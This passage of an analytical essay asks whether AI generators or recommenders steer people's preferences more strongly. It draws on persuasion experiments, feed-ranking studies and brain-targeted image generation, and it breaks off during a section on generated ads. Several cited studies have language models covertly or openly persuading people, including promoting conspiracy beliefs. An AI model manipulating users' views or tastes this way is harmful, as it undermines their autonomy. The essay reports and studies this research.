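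Creators who want to reach this user will add sensationalism until the user is about to lose interest, and then just enough quality to prevent that. If α is 1 and t is 2, a post with 2 units of sensationalism needs no quality, while one with 6 units needs 2 units of quality. Higher-quality posts are therefore also more sensational.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than if the platform picked at random from the posts they would accept. Once creators have adapted, it can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Making tricks harder for creators to use can also lower the average quality of what users see.

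Some evidence supports the link between quality and tricks. In a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, tweets that readers judged angrier tended to have more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Both correlations are weak, and likes are a doubtful measure of quality.

In this model, ranking and competition are enough to push content to the edge of what users will tolerate, without anyone asking creators for sensational posts. This is a cruder version of the optimization Karpathy expects from video generators. However, users' tastes are fixed in all of these models, so they only cover users' reactions to content.

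The argument also extends to preference shifts. Suppose a music service learns that playing study beats to folk listeners benefits it later, and starts doing so. Musicians who happen to make folk-tinged beats get more plays, and others copy them. The catalogue then fills with songs that help to move folk listeners towards beats, even if no musician knows why these songs are popular.

Selection can also have lasting effects on behaviour without any help from creators. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) describes a field experiment in which a short-video platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo attributes this to users liking the promoted content and the recommender learning to show them more of it. That suggests the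 campaign uncovered an existing taste more than it created a new one, although weeks of extra late-night viewing could also form a habit.

### Rules that punish low effort

A platform could design its ranking to get the content it wants. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (2026), Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues study creators who release new work in every round while the ranking learns from their past work. They prove that with standard learning algorithms, creators' effort falls towards zero. These algorithms change their recommendations less and less as evidence accumulates, so the effort a musician puts into a song now barely improves their chances of being recommended later.

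Suppose costs rise with the square of effort, creators value each round at 90% of the one before, and the learning rate is one over the square root of the number of rounds. Effort is then at most 0.09 after 10,000 rounds and 0.009 after a million, under Hu and colleagues' formula.

They propose that the platform set a standard and permanently stop recommending any creator who falls below it. The best standard is just under the point where creators would give up. For ten creators competing for the same audience, that is about 0.3, and the creators keep meeting it until the final round. If the platform promises the whole audience to one creator, the standard can rise to about 0.95, because the reward for meeting it is ten times as large.

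Hu and colleagues also propose a version in which each creator has a separate standard, based on the users that creator should serve. If there are at least as many creators as types of user, and any effort up to a fixed limit is almost no burden to creators, every type can get content that suits it perfectly. This result assumes the platform sees everything creators make, including work it never recommends.

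A platform can also have financial reasons to manage creators. Chen, Li and Preuss (2025), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, find that the most profitable ranking filters out weak creators, shows middling ones only to interested viewers and spreads the work of the strongest well beyond their natural audience. The 2026 version of the paper adds that a platform may show some viewers content that isn't worth their time, because their attention gives creators a reason to make something better for others.

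Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, imagine the extreme case of an "omnipotent" recommender that can get any creator to make anything. It would treat its data on users as perfect market research and choose what each creator makes so as to serve the whole population as well as possible, much as a city might decide where to put its fire stations. With as many creators as users, it could give each person their ideal item and steer preferences as effectively as a generator with the same range.

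### What a generator cannot supply

The superset argument holds only if a generator can output every catalogue item, or something with the same effect. That isn't true of many popular items. A generator can imitate a friend's writing or a famous singer, but it can't share the friend's actual holiday photos, and fans may want the real singer. It can't report the score of a match in progress unless someone supplies it, and a video made for one person can't offer the pleasure of watching what everyone else is watching. A generator could fake some of these things, but the effect would last only as long as the user believed the fake.

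About 541,000 tracks, or 0.2% of the total, accounted for half of all music streaming in 2025. If listeners cared only about how a song sounds, and had very different tastes, they would probably spread their listening more widely. A preference for known artists and shared hits could explain this concentration, but so could rankings and marketing that favour popular songs.

People often pick up tastes from friends and from artists they admire, so items from these sources may be especially useful for shifting preferences. A recommender can choose which friend's playlist to show someone, and so can a platform with both a catalogue and a generator.

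Knowing that a song is AI-made may also reduce its appeal. The *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) covered 9,000 people in eight countries. Of those who use streaming services, 41% would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45% a year earlier, while 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

Most people don't seem to notice AI-generated music when it isn't labelled. In the same survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer checked the libraries of over 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% had at least one such track. The gap is large, although the two groups were different people and a single track was enough to count.

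Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that 97% of people in a blind test couldn't tell two AI songs from one human song. If passing meant classifying all three songs correctly, people who flipped a coin for each song would have failed only 87.5% of the time.

This suggests that a label could put off many listeners who would otherwise have enjoyed a generated song. But people don't always act on what they say in surveys. To test this properly, researchers would need to play the same songs to similar listeners with and without the label, then track what they chose later. Deezer's streaming data can't show whether labels put listeners off. Fully AI-generated tracks get only 1–3% of its streams, but Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations and judged up to 85% of their streams in 2025 to be fraudulent. Elsewhere, some AI-generated tracks are gaining popularity,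 according to Luminate's midyear figures, reported in *Latin and country surge in the US* (Sherman, 2026).

Another weakness of generators may be that they produce a narrower range of content than human creators do. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) proves a related result in a model where every creator has access to the same generator. Unless the generator reproduces the human mix of content exactly, no combination of quality threshold and payment will make the platform's mix match the human one. But a different mix isn't necessarily narrower. The low variety of the tailored ads in the NextAds test is more direct evidence of narrowness, but only among ads for the same user.

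Narrow output matters less for how well a generator could steer preferences than for everyday use. A music generator that keeps producing the same few styles might still produce others with a better prompt or more training.

### Where the creator loop falls short

Real platforms are far from omnipotent. Boutilier and colleagues point out that creators have their own skills, interests, costs and beliefs. A folk singer may refuse to add a drum loop however many plays it would bring. Creators also know less than the platform, because each sees only a small part of the audience. A platform could tell them more, but then it would have to explain what it wanted, and some creators might object to helping change listeners' tastes.

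Boutilier and colleagues write in *Recommender Ecosystems*, a shorter version of the same work, that few large platforms, if any, optimise across their whole population of users and creators. They give an example with two creators and eight users. Five users prefer creator A and three prefer creator B, but a creator with fewer than four users leaves. If the platform gives every user their favourite, B leaves and B's three fans are left with A. If it sends B one user who only slightly prefers A, both creators stay. A typical recommender may therefore shrink the range of content it will need later.

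Audience size is a bigger obstacle. Spotify pays royalties only for tracks with at least 1,000 plays in 12 months. A musician who wrote a song for one listener would earn no royalties there unless that person played it nearly three times a day. Musicians can afford to write for groups of listeners, but someone whose taste falls between the groups has to accept the nearest fit.

The same is true of gaps in the path from folk to study beats. Musicians would have good reason to fill them if a million folk listeners could follow the same path, but nobody will fill them for just one person. A responsive catalogue is therefore much better at moving large groups in the same direction than at moving each person in a different one.

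Generation removes much of this obstacle. A platform can produce a song for one listener without persuading a musician to make it or finding an audience to pay for the musician's time. The song can be ready within minutes, as Kuaishou's generated videos are. Boutilier and colleagues themselves say it is "not far-fetched" to imagine recommenders generating content in some cases.

Creators can use generators too, which speeds up the catalogue's response. Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Someone with a music generator could notice a gap between folk and study beats in the morning and fill it by the afternoon. But they would still have to guess from public trends what the platform knows about each listener, and they would need enough plays to make the upload worthwhile.

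Generating a song doesn't make it famous or give people a shared event to talk about. A platform that generates songs also has to learn from reactions what will change a particular listener's taste, just as one that recommends them does. Generation has its clearest advantage over even a very responsive catalogue in conversation, because no creator can upload an answer to an objection that someone raised a few seconds ago.

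## The case that audiences limit both channels

In the song model, the generator scored 10 and the recommender about 6, but those scores measure how strongly a listener reacts. On the third view, a stronger reaction does not necessarily change the listener's preferences correspondingly more.

Whether the generator keeps its lead depends on how audiences resist. If listeners resist half of every push, both systems lose half their effect, and the generator is still ahead by the same proportion. Its proportional lead shrinks only if the effect levels off as reactions get stronger. Suppose a reaction of strength s shifts taste by 5s/(s + 2) points (the formula is invented). The shift always stays below 5 points, and a reaction of strength 2 produces half of that. The recommender's best song, with a reaction of strength 6, then shifts taste by 3.75 points, and the generator's, with a reaction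 of strength 10, shifts it by 4.17. The reaction to the generator's song is 67% stronger, but the shift in taste is only 11% larger.

### What might hold preferences in place

One reason the effect may level off is habituation, the weakening of a response with repetition. If each playing of a drum loop has 80% of the effect of the one before, a thousand playings combined have only five times the effect of the first. A generator can delay this by varying the loop, but a recommender with 100 million tracks can find variations too. If listeners tire of the whole style, new songs in that style won't help either system.

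Friends, radio and old habits also compete with the service and may pull a listener back towards folk. Such competition should matter less for music than for politics, where opponents work hard to win people back.

People who distrust a system may argue with it, discount what it tells them or stop using it. There may also be a limit to how far any message can move someone. A person who already fully supports a policy can't move any further towards it, and people who see a preference, such as loyalty to a political party, as part of who they are may keep it whatever they hear.

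Most of the experiments relevant to these limits measure political opinions and feelings about parties, so they are only indirect evidence about taste in music or films.

### Changing what a feed shows

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 American users during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which picked out posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

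The day after the experiment ended, users rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees cooler than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise (the first ranges from 0.15 to 4.06), but Piccardi and colleagues equate them to at least three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility.

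The reranking also changed users' emotions while they were reading. Anger fell or rose by about 5 points out of 100, depending on the group, but the survey afterwards found no significant difference in emotions. The emotional reaction seems to have passed quickly, while a small change in attitude lasted at least a day longer. Distrust can't have done much to limit that change, because 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users basically can't notice the reranking.

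A much longer experiment found a similarly small effect. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that researchers randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings of their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the same election. The alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties' supporters by an average of 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees.

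If the change of 2 degrees a week that Piccardi and colleagues found had continued, it would have exceeded 50 degrees after six months. The effect therefore seems to level off, but the two experiments changed feeds in different ways. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, and the alternative rankings in the other experiment may have been weaker from the start.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American X users in the summer of 2023 to spend about seven weeks on either the platform's own algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of attitudes to policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4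 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and their hostility to the other party did not change detectably.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, and an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram had found the same. This is weak evidence that feeds don't matter, because Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds, which the algorithm doesn't control, had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Users who later turn the algorithm off would therefore still see much of what it had led them to.

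This is a problem for the case that audiences limit steering. Even if people's opinions tend to return to where they were, a recommender can change the choices that determine what people see later. Music services have similar features, such as followed artists and saved playlists. However, the 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed had chosen to avoid the algorithm, so they may respond to it differently from other people. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other observed differences, but not for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

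YouTube-style recommendations have shown less effect. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found limited effects on political attitudes in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They designed the recommendations to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics of YouTube describe. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes on a custom-built site before the researchers surveyed them, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. That is long enough to rule out a large immediate effect but far too short to test whether preferences change gradually.

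### How far a generated argument can move someone

Language models have produced much larger immediate effects in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

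People who talked to an AI moved about 13 points further towards the proposal than people who chatted about a non-political topic. Ordinary members of the public shifted people by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and had done about eight hours of paid preparation, with a top prize of £1,000.

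Any limit on how much a short conversation can persuade people is well above what expert humans achieve. Of the people who opposed a proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people.

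The AI's advantage over human debaters came from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one, and its effect was 4.2 points larger.

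Across the groups in the experiments, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If that pattern continued, gaining another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims, or eight a minute, and a further 4.2 points would take about 350. Returns would diminish steeply, although this calculation extrapolates from a correlation across only 13 groups.

This also makes the experiments weaker evidence for the superset argument than they first appear. Delivering many ordinary facts quickly may have been enough to persuade people without a new argument, and a system could partly do that by selecting from a stock of facts. But Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether every claim adds a little, or whether making more claims raises the chance of reaching the one that convinces a particular person. The second explanation would favour a generator that could work out which claim that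 was.

People also seem to move less when their preferences are more settled. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes a study in which a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100, much less than the 13 points for policy proposals. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in party loyalty. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks.

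Audiences may also limit attempts to strengthen a preference more than attempts to weaken it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to make people more or less sure of their views. The AI lowered their confidence for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could raise it.

### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again after a median of ten months. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Previous follow-ups of AI conversations had stopped at one or two months.

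The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked to an AI or to a professional canvasser about Save the Children and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

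These results strongly support the distinction between a reaction and a preference shift. About six-sevenths of the AI's effect on opinions disappeared, and its lead over humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. But a lasting shift of 1.9 points from a single 14-minute conversation could still matter if the effects of many conversations add up.

Suppose people have one such conversation a month, and each works as well as the first. If the effect of each conversation shrinks by the same percentage every month, a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months means a loss of about 17% a month. The total shift would then build up to about 74 points, which is impossible for anyone who starts near the middle of a 100-point scale. If instead most of the effect vanishes within days and 1.9 points stay for good, a year of conversations would leave a shift of about 23 points. Later conversations almost certainly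 have less effect than the first, but how much less is unknown, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

### Persuasion that people don't ask for

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, come closest to testing repeated persuasion in everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

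The second figure shows that people's opinions on this policy moved a long way, at least in the short run, once they discussed it directly, so the first figure doesn't mean that their opinions are hard to change. A more likely explanation is that the covert chatbot had few chances to make its case, because most people don't spend much time asking a chatbot about economic policy. It's also harder to make a full argument without revealing that you are making one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment in which a chatbot was likewise less persuasive when instructed to hide its intent.

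Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk from AI persuasion, because a chatbot can't force its users to have a persuasive conversation. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) similarly points out that most persuasion studies make sure participants see the message. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that studies agree AI is highly persuasive, but there is no evidence of this in real campaigns. That lack of evidence is a weak argument against real-world influence, because a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) makes the more modest point that turning persuasive ability into real-world influence may be difficult.

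Entertainment services face much less of this difficulty. A chatbot can discuss economic policy only when the subject comes up, but a music service plays music whenever someone uses it. The folk listener in the earlier example hears 30 to 55 minutes of study beats a day without agreeing to a conversation about them. A shortage of opportunities to influence people would therefore do little to protect that listener's taste.

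### Distrust and competing voices

Telling people that a system is trying to persuade them seems to help them resist it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot working for a policy campaign, and disclosing its persuasive intent made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a similar benefit from teaching people a little about AI.

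Merely knowing that the other party is an AI may have the opposite effect. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more. They tended to see an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

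People are also poor at telling when to be suspicious. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had made things up. So distrust seems to protect people when something prompts it, but not reliably otherwise. A playlist or a new song gives a listener even less to be suspicious of than an argument does.

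There is better evidence that competing messages can undo persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Depending on its instructions, the model could substantially raise or lower their belief in the theory, but later corrections reversed the increases. This shows that people remain open to opposing messages after being persuaded, but it doesn't show that they resist persuasion. Somebody still has to provide the correction, which may never happen if the same system supplies most of what a person sees or hears.

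### Taste

There is little evidence on taste itself. The experiments above measured opinions, feelings and donations, and the tests of generated music described earlier measured only reactions. None of them shows whether weeks of generated music, images or fiction change what people choose afterwards.

Older psychology research gives some reason to expect repeated exposure to change preferences. Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people tend to like unfamiliar words and symbols more after seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. James Cutting later showed students lesser-known Impressionist paintings during lectures and found that the students' usual preference for more famous ones largely disappeared. But when other researchers repeatedly showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of sentimental cottages whom critics despise, the students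 came to like them less.

These studies used existing pictures, so they are about selection, and they showed people each picture only briefly. They suggest that exposure can change taste, but not always in the intended direction. If the Kinkade result holds more widely, a service could not make people like just anything by repeating it often enough. Generators would then have an advantage only if they could make things that people like more as they get to know them, which is harder than making a good first impression.

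It's unclear whether taste is easier or harder to change than political opinion. A listener has less reason to defend a liking for folk music than a view on immigration, and spends more time with music than with political arguments. But a list of facts won't make someone enjoy a drum loop, so presenting many facts, the method that worked best for persuading people about policy, may be useless for music.

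### Why the effect sizes are not comparable

The largest effects come from generated conversations and the smallest mostly from changes to feeds, which might suggest that generation steers preferences more strongly than recommendation does.

| Experiment | What changed | Exposure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts on X | 7 days | 2.1 to 2.5 degrees out of 100 |
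| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | About 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations |
| *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* | Ranking on three platforms | 6 months | 0.03 standard deviations |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One AI conversation | 14 minutes | About 13 points out of 100, later 1.9 |
| Velez and colleagues | Covert AI argument | 8 weeks | 0.034 standard deviations |
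| Velez and colleagues | One open AI conversation | One session | 0.36 standard deviations |

Effect sizes are hard to compare partly because their units differ. A degree of warmth towards a party is not equivalent to a point of agreement with a policy, and the size of a standard deviation depends on how much people differ to begin with. Even within Velez and colleagues' experiment, the covert effect was about a tenth of the open one in standard deviations but about a twentieth in percentage points.

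A more serious problem is that the systems were used for different purposes. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI which opinion to promote and measured that opinion. X's algorithm promotes posts for other purposes, and its effect on views about Ukraine was probably a by-product. A recommender that chose every post to change one opinion might have a much larger effect, while a chatbot that wasn't instructed to persuade might have hardly any.

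The experiments also differ in how much attention participants gave the material and in what the comparison groups did. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to discuss a single policy and compared them with people who had discussed something unrelated. Gauthier and colleagues' participants scrolled through a feed as usual, and about 15% said they had not kept to their assigned setting most of the time. Their comparison group was also reading X, where it would have seen many of the same political stories.

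A study's result also depends heavily on when the researchers ask. Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of about 13 points within minutes and 1.9 points after ten months. Researchers can't infer effects on actions from effects on opinions, either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that an AI's effects on the two can be unrelated.

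## Direct comparisons of selected and generated material

A fair comparison of selection and generation would show similar people the best existing items and the best generated ones, with both systems given the same target and information. Few studies come close to this. Neuroscientists have compared how well photographs and generated images excite parts of the brain. Kuaishou has compared stored ads with generated ones. Three researchers at Princeton have compared putting a book at the top of a list with talking people into choosing it.

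### Images made for monkey neurons

Neurons in the visual parts of the brain fire more for some images than for others. Researchers can therefore treat the firing rate as a score and search for the image that raises it most, much as a music service searches for the song that keeps someone listening. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, did this with macaque monkeys that had electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex, where many neurons respond to complex things such as faces. Each experiment went like this:

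1. A neural network turns lists of 4,096 numbers into images. The first 40 images are random grey textures.
2. The monkey sees each image for a tenth of a second while the electrode records the firing.
3. A genetic algorithm keeps the ten lists that produced the most firing and makes 30 new ones by mixing lists and changing some numbers at random.
4. The network draws the new images, and the cycle repeats up to 250 times over one to three hours.

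The researchers mixed existing pictures, mostly photographs, into the sequence, using a set of 108 in some experiments and a set of 2,550 in others. Across 46 experiments in six monkeys, the strongest response to a generated image differed significantly from the strongest response to an existing one in 25. The generated image produced the stronger response in 24 of those.

Comparing the strongest responses could bias the result toward the generator, because firing is noisy and a run of 210 generations produces over 6,000 images, each of which could get a high reading by chance. For one neuron, Ponce and colleagues checked this two days later by showing the 2,550 existing pictures again with the top image from each generation, 10 to 12 times each. The images from late generations still drew the strongest responses. At a site in another monkey, photographs of a person who visits the animals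 every day in a mask and gown drew slightly stronger responses than the generated images, by 3.7% of the site's maximum firing rate.

In a further test in three monkeys, the researchers used the final generated image to guide selection. They searched collections of about 60,000 or 100,300 pictures for the ten most similar to it, as measured by an image-recognition network. These pictures excited the neurons more than dissimilar ones did, but less than the generated images did. Selection therefore fell short even with a guide to what the neurons responded to, although the collection could have contained a better match, because the network's measure of similarity may differ from the neuron's.

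The researchers ran the same procedure on artificial neurons in an image-recognition network, which let them use a much larger collection of photographs. The generated images often produced more activity than any of the 1.4 million photographs. For one artificial neuron, the generated image produced about 1.4 times as much activity as the best photograph.

### Photographs and generated images in people

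Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and so measures whole areas of the brain, not single neurons. They trained a response model for each of eight people, using scans taken while that person looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, and averaged the eight models' predictions. They used this average to pick the 40 photographs with the highest predicted response out of 72,000, and to guide an image generator, BigGAN, in making 40 images with a high predicted response. Six new people then looked at both sets in a scanner.

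The researchers did this for three target areas, which respond mainly to faces, bodies and written words. They found no significant difference between the two sets in the face and body areas, but the photographs did better in the word area. BigGAN can't produce readable text, so its images showed things like bottles, watches and speedometers with illegible markings, while the photographs included road signs.

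The images also affected untargeted neighbouring areas. Generated images did better in one face area and one body area, and photographs did better in another face area and one word area.

In a second session, Gu and colleagues adjusted the response model to each of the six people and tailored new images to that person's face area. Generated images tailored to the person got stronger responses than those tailored to somebody else in three of the five face areas measured, but not in the target area. Tailoring the photographs had no benefit in any of the five areas. Gu and colleagues suggest that a generator can keep adjusting an image to suit one person, whereas a fixed collection may not have a photograph that fits.

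That supports the argument that generation is better suited to individuals. But even after tailoring, generated images and photographs did not differ significantly in the target area. Generated images did better in one of the other four face areas, and photographs did better in another.

### Why the results differ

The size of the collection is a poor explanation, because the 2,550 pictures used in monkey experiments were at least as hard to beat as Gu and colleagues' 72,000 photographs. Gu and colleagues measured the average response to the best 40 photographs, most of which are not as good as the very best one. In the song model, the best 40 songs out of 72,000 average about 3.5, the same score as the single best song out of 2,550. Ponce and colleagues also found their best picture by trying every one on the neuron, while Gu and colleagues relied on predictions.

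The quality of the feedback differed more. In the monkey experiments, the algorithm received the neuron's measured response to each new image, so it could drop images that didn't work. In the human experiment, the generator relied only on a response model, which in the first session was based entirely on other people's brain data. Gu and colleagues found that the more accurately the model predicted a person's responses, the better the images chosen with it worked on that person. They think the lack of live feedback partly explains why their effects were weaker than those in animals.

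A poor response model harms both selection and generation, but it should harm generation more, because generated images can fall outside the response model's training distribution. Gu and colleagues limited this problem by setting BigGAN to favour realism over variety, which probably narrowed the range of images. The response model then predicted responses to generated images only slightly less well than responses to photographs, and the difference could be due to chance.

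The targets also differed. An electrode records from one neuron or a small cluster, and the best image for it may be an odd combination of shapes and colours that appears in no photograph. An fMRI scan averages over a whole area, and an area that responds to faces responds well to many photographs of faces. Averaging may leave only a few features that matter, which favours a large catalogue in the song model. If about 12 features mattered equally, a generator limited to songs of typical length would score 3.5, tying with the best 40 of 72,000.

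The last difference is the generator, which Wang and Ponce (2026) tested directly in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* by running two generators on the same neurons at the same time. One was a texture-like generator similar to the one in the 2019 experiments, and the other was BigGAN. They counted a run as a success if firing rose significantly.

| Area of the monkey brain | Texture-like generator | BigGAN |
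|---|---|---|
| V1 (earliest stage of visual processing) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (middle stage) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex (later stage) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

BigGAN can make endless images, but it tends to make recognisable objects whatever the target, which did not help with neurons in V1. Having many possible outputs therefore does not make a generator powerful if they are all of the wrong kind. However, the two generators did equally well in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, one of the areas Ponce and colleagues studied in 2019, so the choice of generator probably explains only part of the gap between the monkey and human results.

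### Newer brain experiments

Both the 2019 and the 2023 comparisons used generators that are now badly out of date. Current image generators can write legible text, for example, so photographs might no longer beat generated images in the word area if the comparison were repeated.

In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) ran a newer test using diffusion, the method behind many modern image generators. They targeted the amygdala, a brain area involved in emotion. They started with 65 photographs that a response model predicted would have almost no effect on it, and changed each one step by step to raise the predicted response. Many turned into faces with strong expressions, open mouths and visible teeth. The researchers compared the generated images with the 65 photographs that had the highest predicted response out of 72,000.

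Six new people saw every image twice in a scanner. The generated and selected images both excited the amygdala clearly more than the neutral photographs did, with no detectable difference between the two sets (p = 0.87). The generator had turned ordinary photographs into images about as effective as the top 0.1% of the collection, though the test may have missed a small advantage for the generated images. The test also didn't include the strongest images the generator could make, because Chen and colleagues ended each run early to keep the images varied.

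They also tried to reduce the amygdala's response. The best photographs for this clearly lowered it compared with the neutral ones. The generated images seemed to as well, but that result could be chance (p = 0.09).

Of 378 brain areas, 78 responded differently to the exciting photographs and the exciting generated images. The generated images affected some visual areas more strongly, perhaps because of their bright colours and textures, while the photographs had more effect on areas involved in movement, bodies and social interaction. Two items can therefore be equally effective at producing a target response and still affect the viewer differently in other ways.

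Before the scans, a separate response model predicted that generated images would produce stronger responses than the best photographs in most people and most visual areas. Chen and colleagues didn't test those predictions in a scanner, and they warn that the method may exploit the model's errors on unfamiliar images. Any argument for generation that relies on a response model's scores has the same weakness.

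Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, gave a generator live feedback from people, as Ponce and colleagues had done with monkeys. Ten participants each memorised a target image and then looked at new images while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). The system used the recordings to make each round's images more like the target, and the participants' ratings of similarity rose over ten rounds.

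In a separate task, people rated how happy or sad each image made them feel, from 0 to 1, and the system used these ratings instead of EEG. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60, which shows that a generator can learn from live reactions within a session. But the experiment didn't include the most pleasant photographs from an existing collection, which might have scored 0.60 or more from the start. Li and colleagues also built a version that searches 600 existing pictures, but they didn't compare the two versions in tests with people.

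Other brain studies test only generation or only selection. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) tested two people and compared images generated for one brain area with images generated for other areas, but not with photographs. *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and Srikant, 2024) used a model to select sentences that strongly raised or lowered activity in the brain's language areas. The response depended most on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was. Selection alone may be enough when a response depends so heavily on a couple of features.

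### Generated advertisements at Kuaishou

Kuaishou's users, unlike people in a scanner, can swipe away, so the advertising system that Cheng and colleagues describe has to hold their attention as well as match their interests. The system represents a user's interests with eight codes, each with 8,192 possible values, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. A language model trained on scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for existing videos turns these codes and the product details into a new script. One software agent then plans the visuals, another adds speech and music, and a third adds subtitles, effects and a call to action, such as a prompt to buy. The agents check whether the parts fit together and revise the video in at most two rounds.

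For example, the system might predict that a woman aged 25 to 34 is interested in baby care, household essentials and good value. It would combine those interests with a product to make an ad in a style she is likely to enjoy.

The minimum standards for quality and for matching the user's interests enter the training reward as penalties:

reward = feedback − λ₁ × max(0, τ₁ − match) − λ₂ × max(0, τ₂ − quality)

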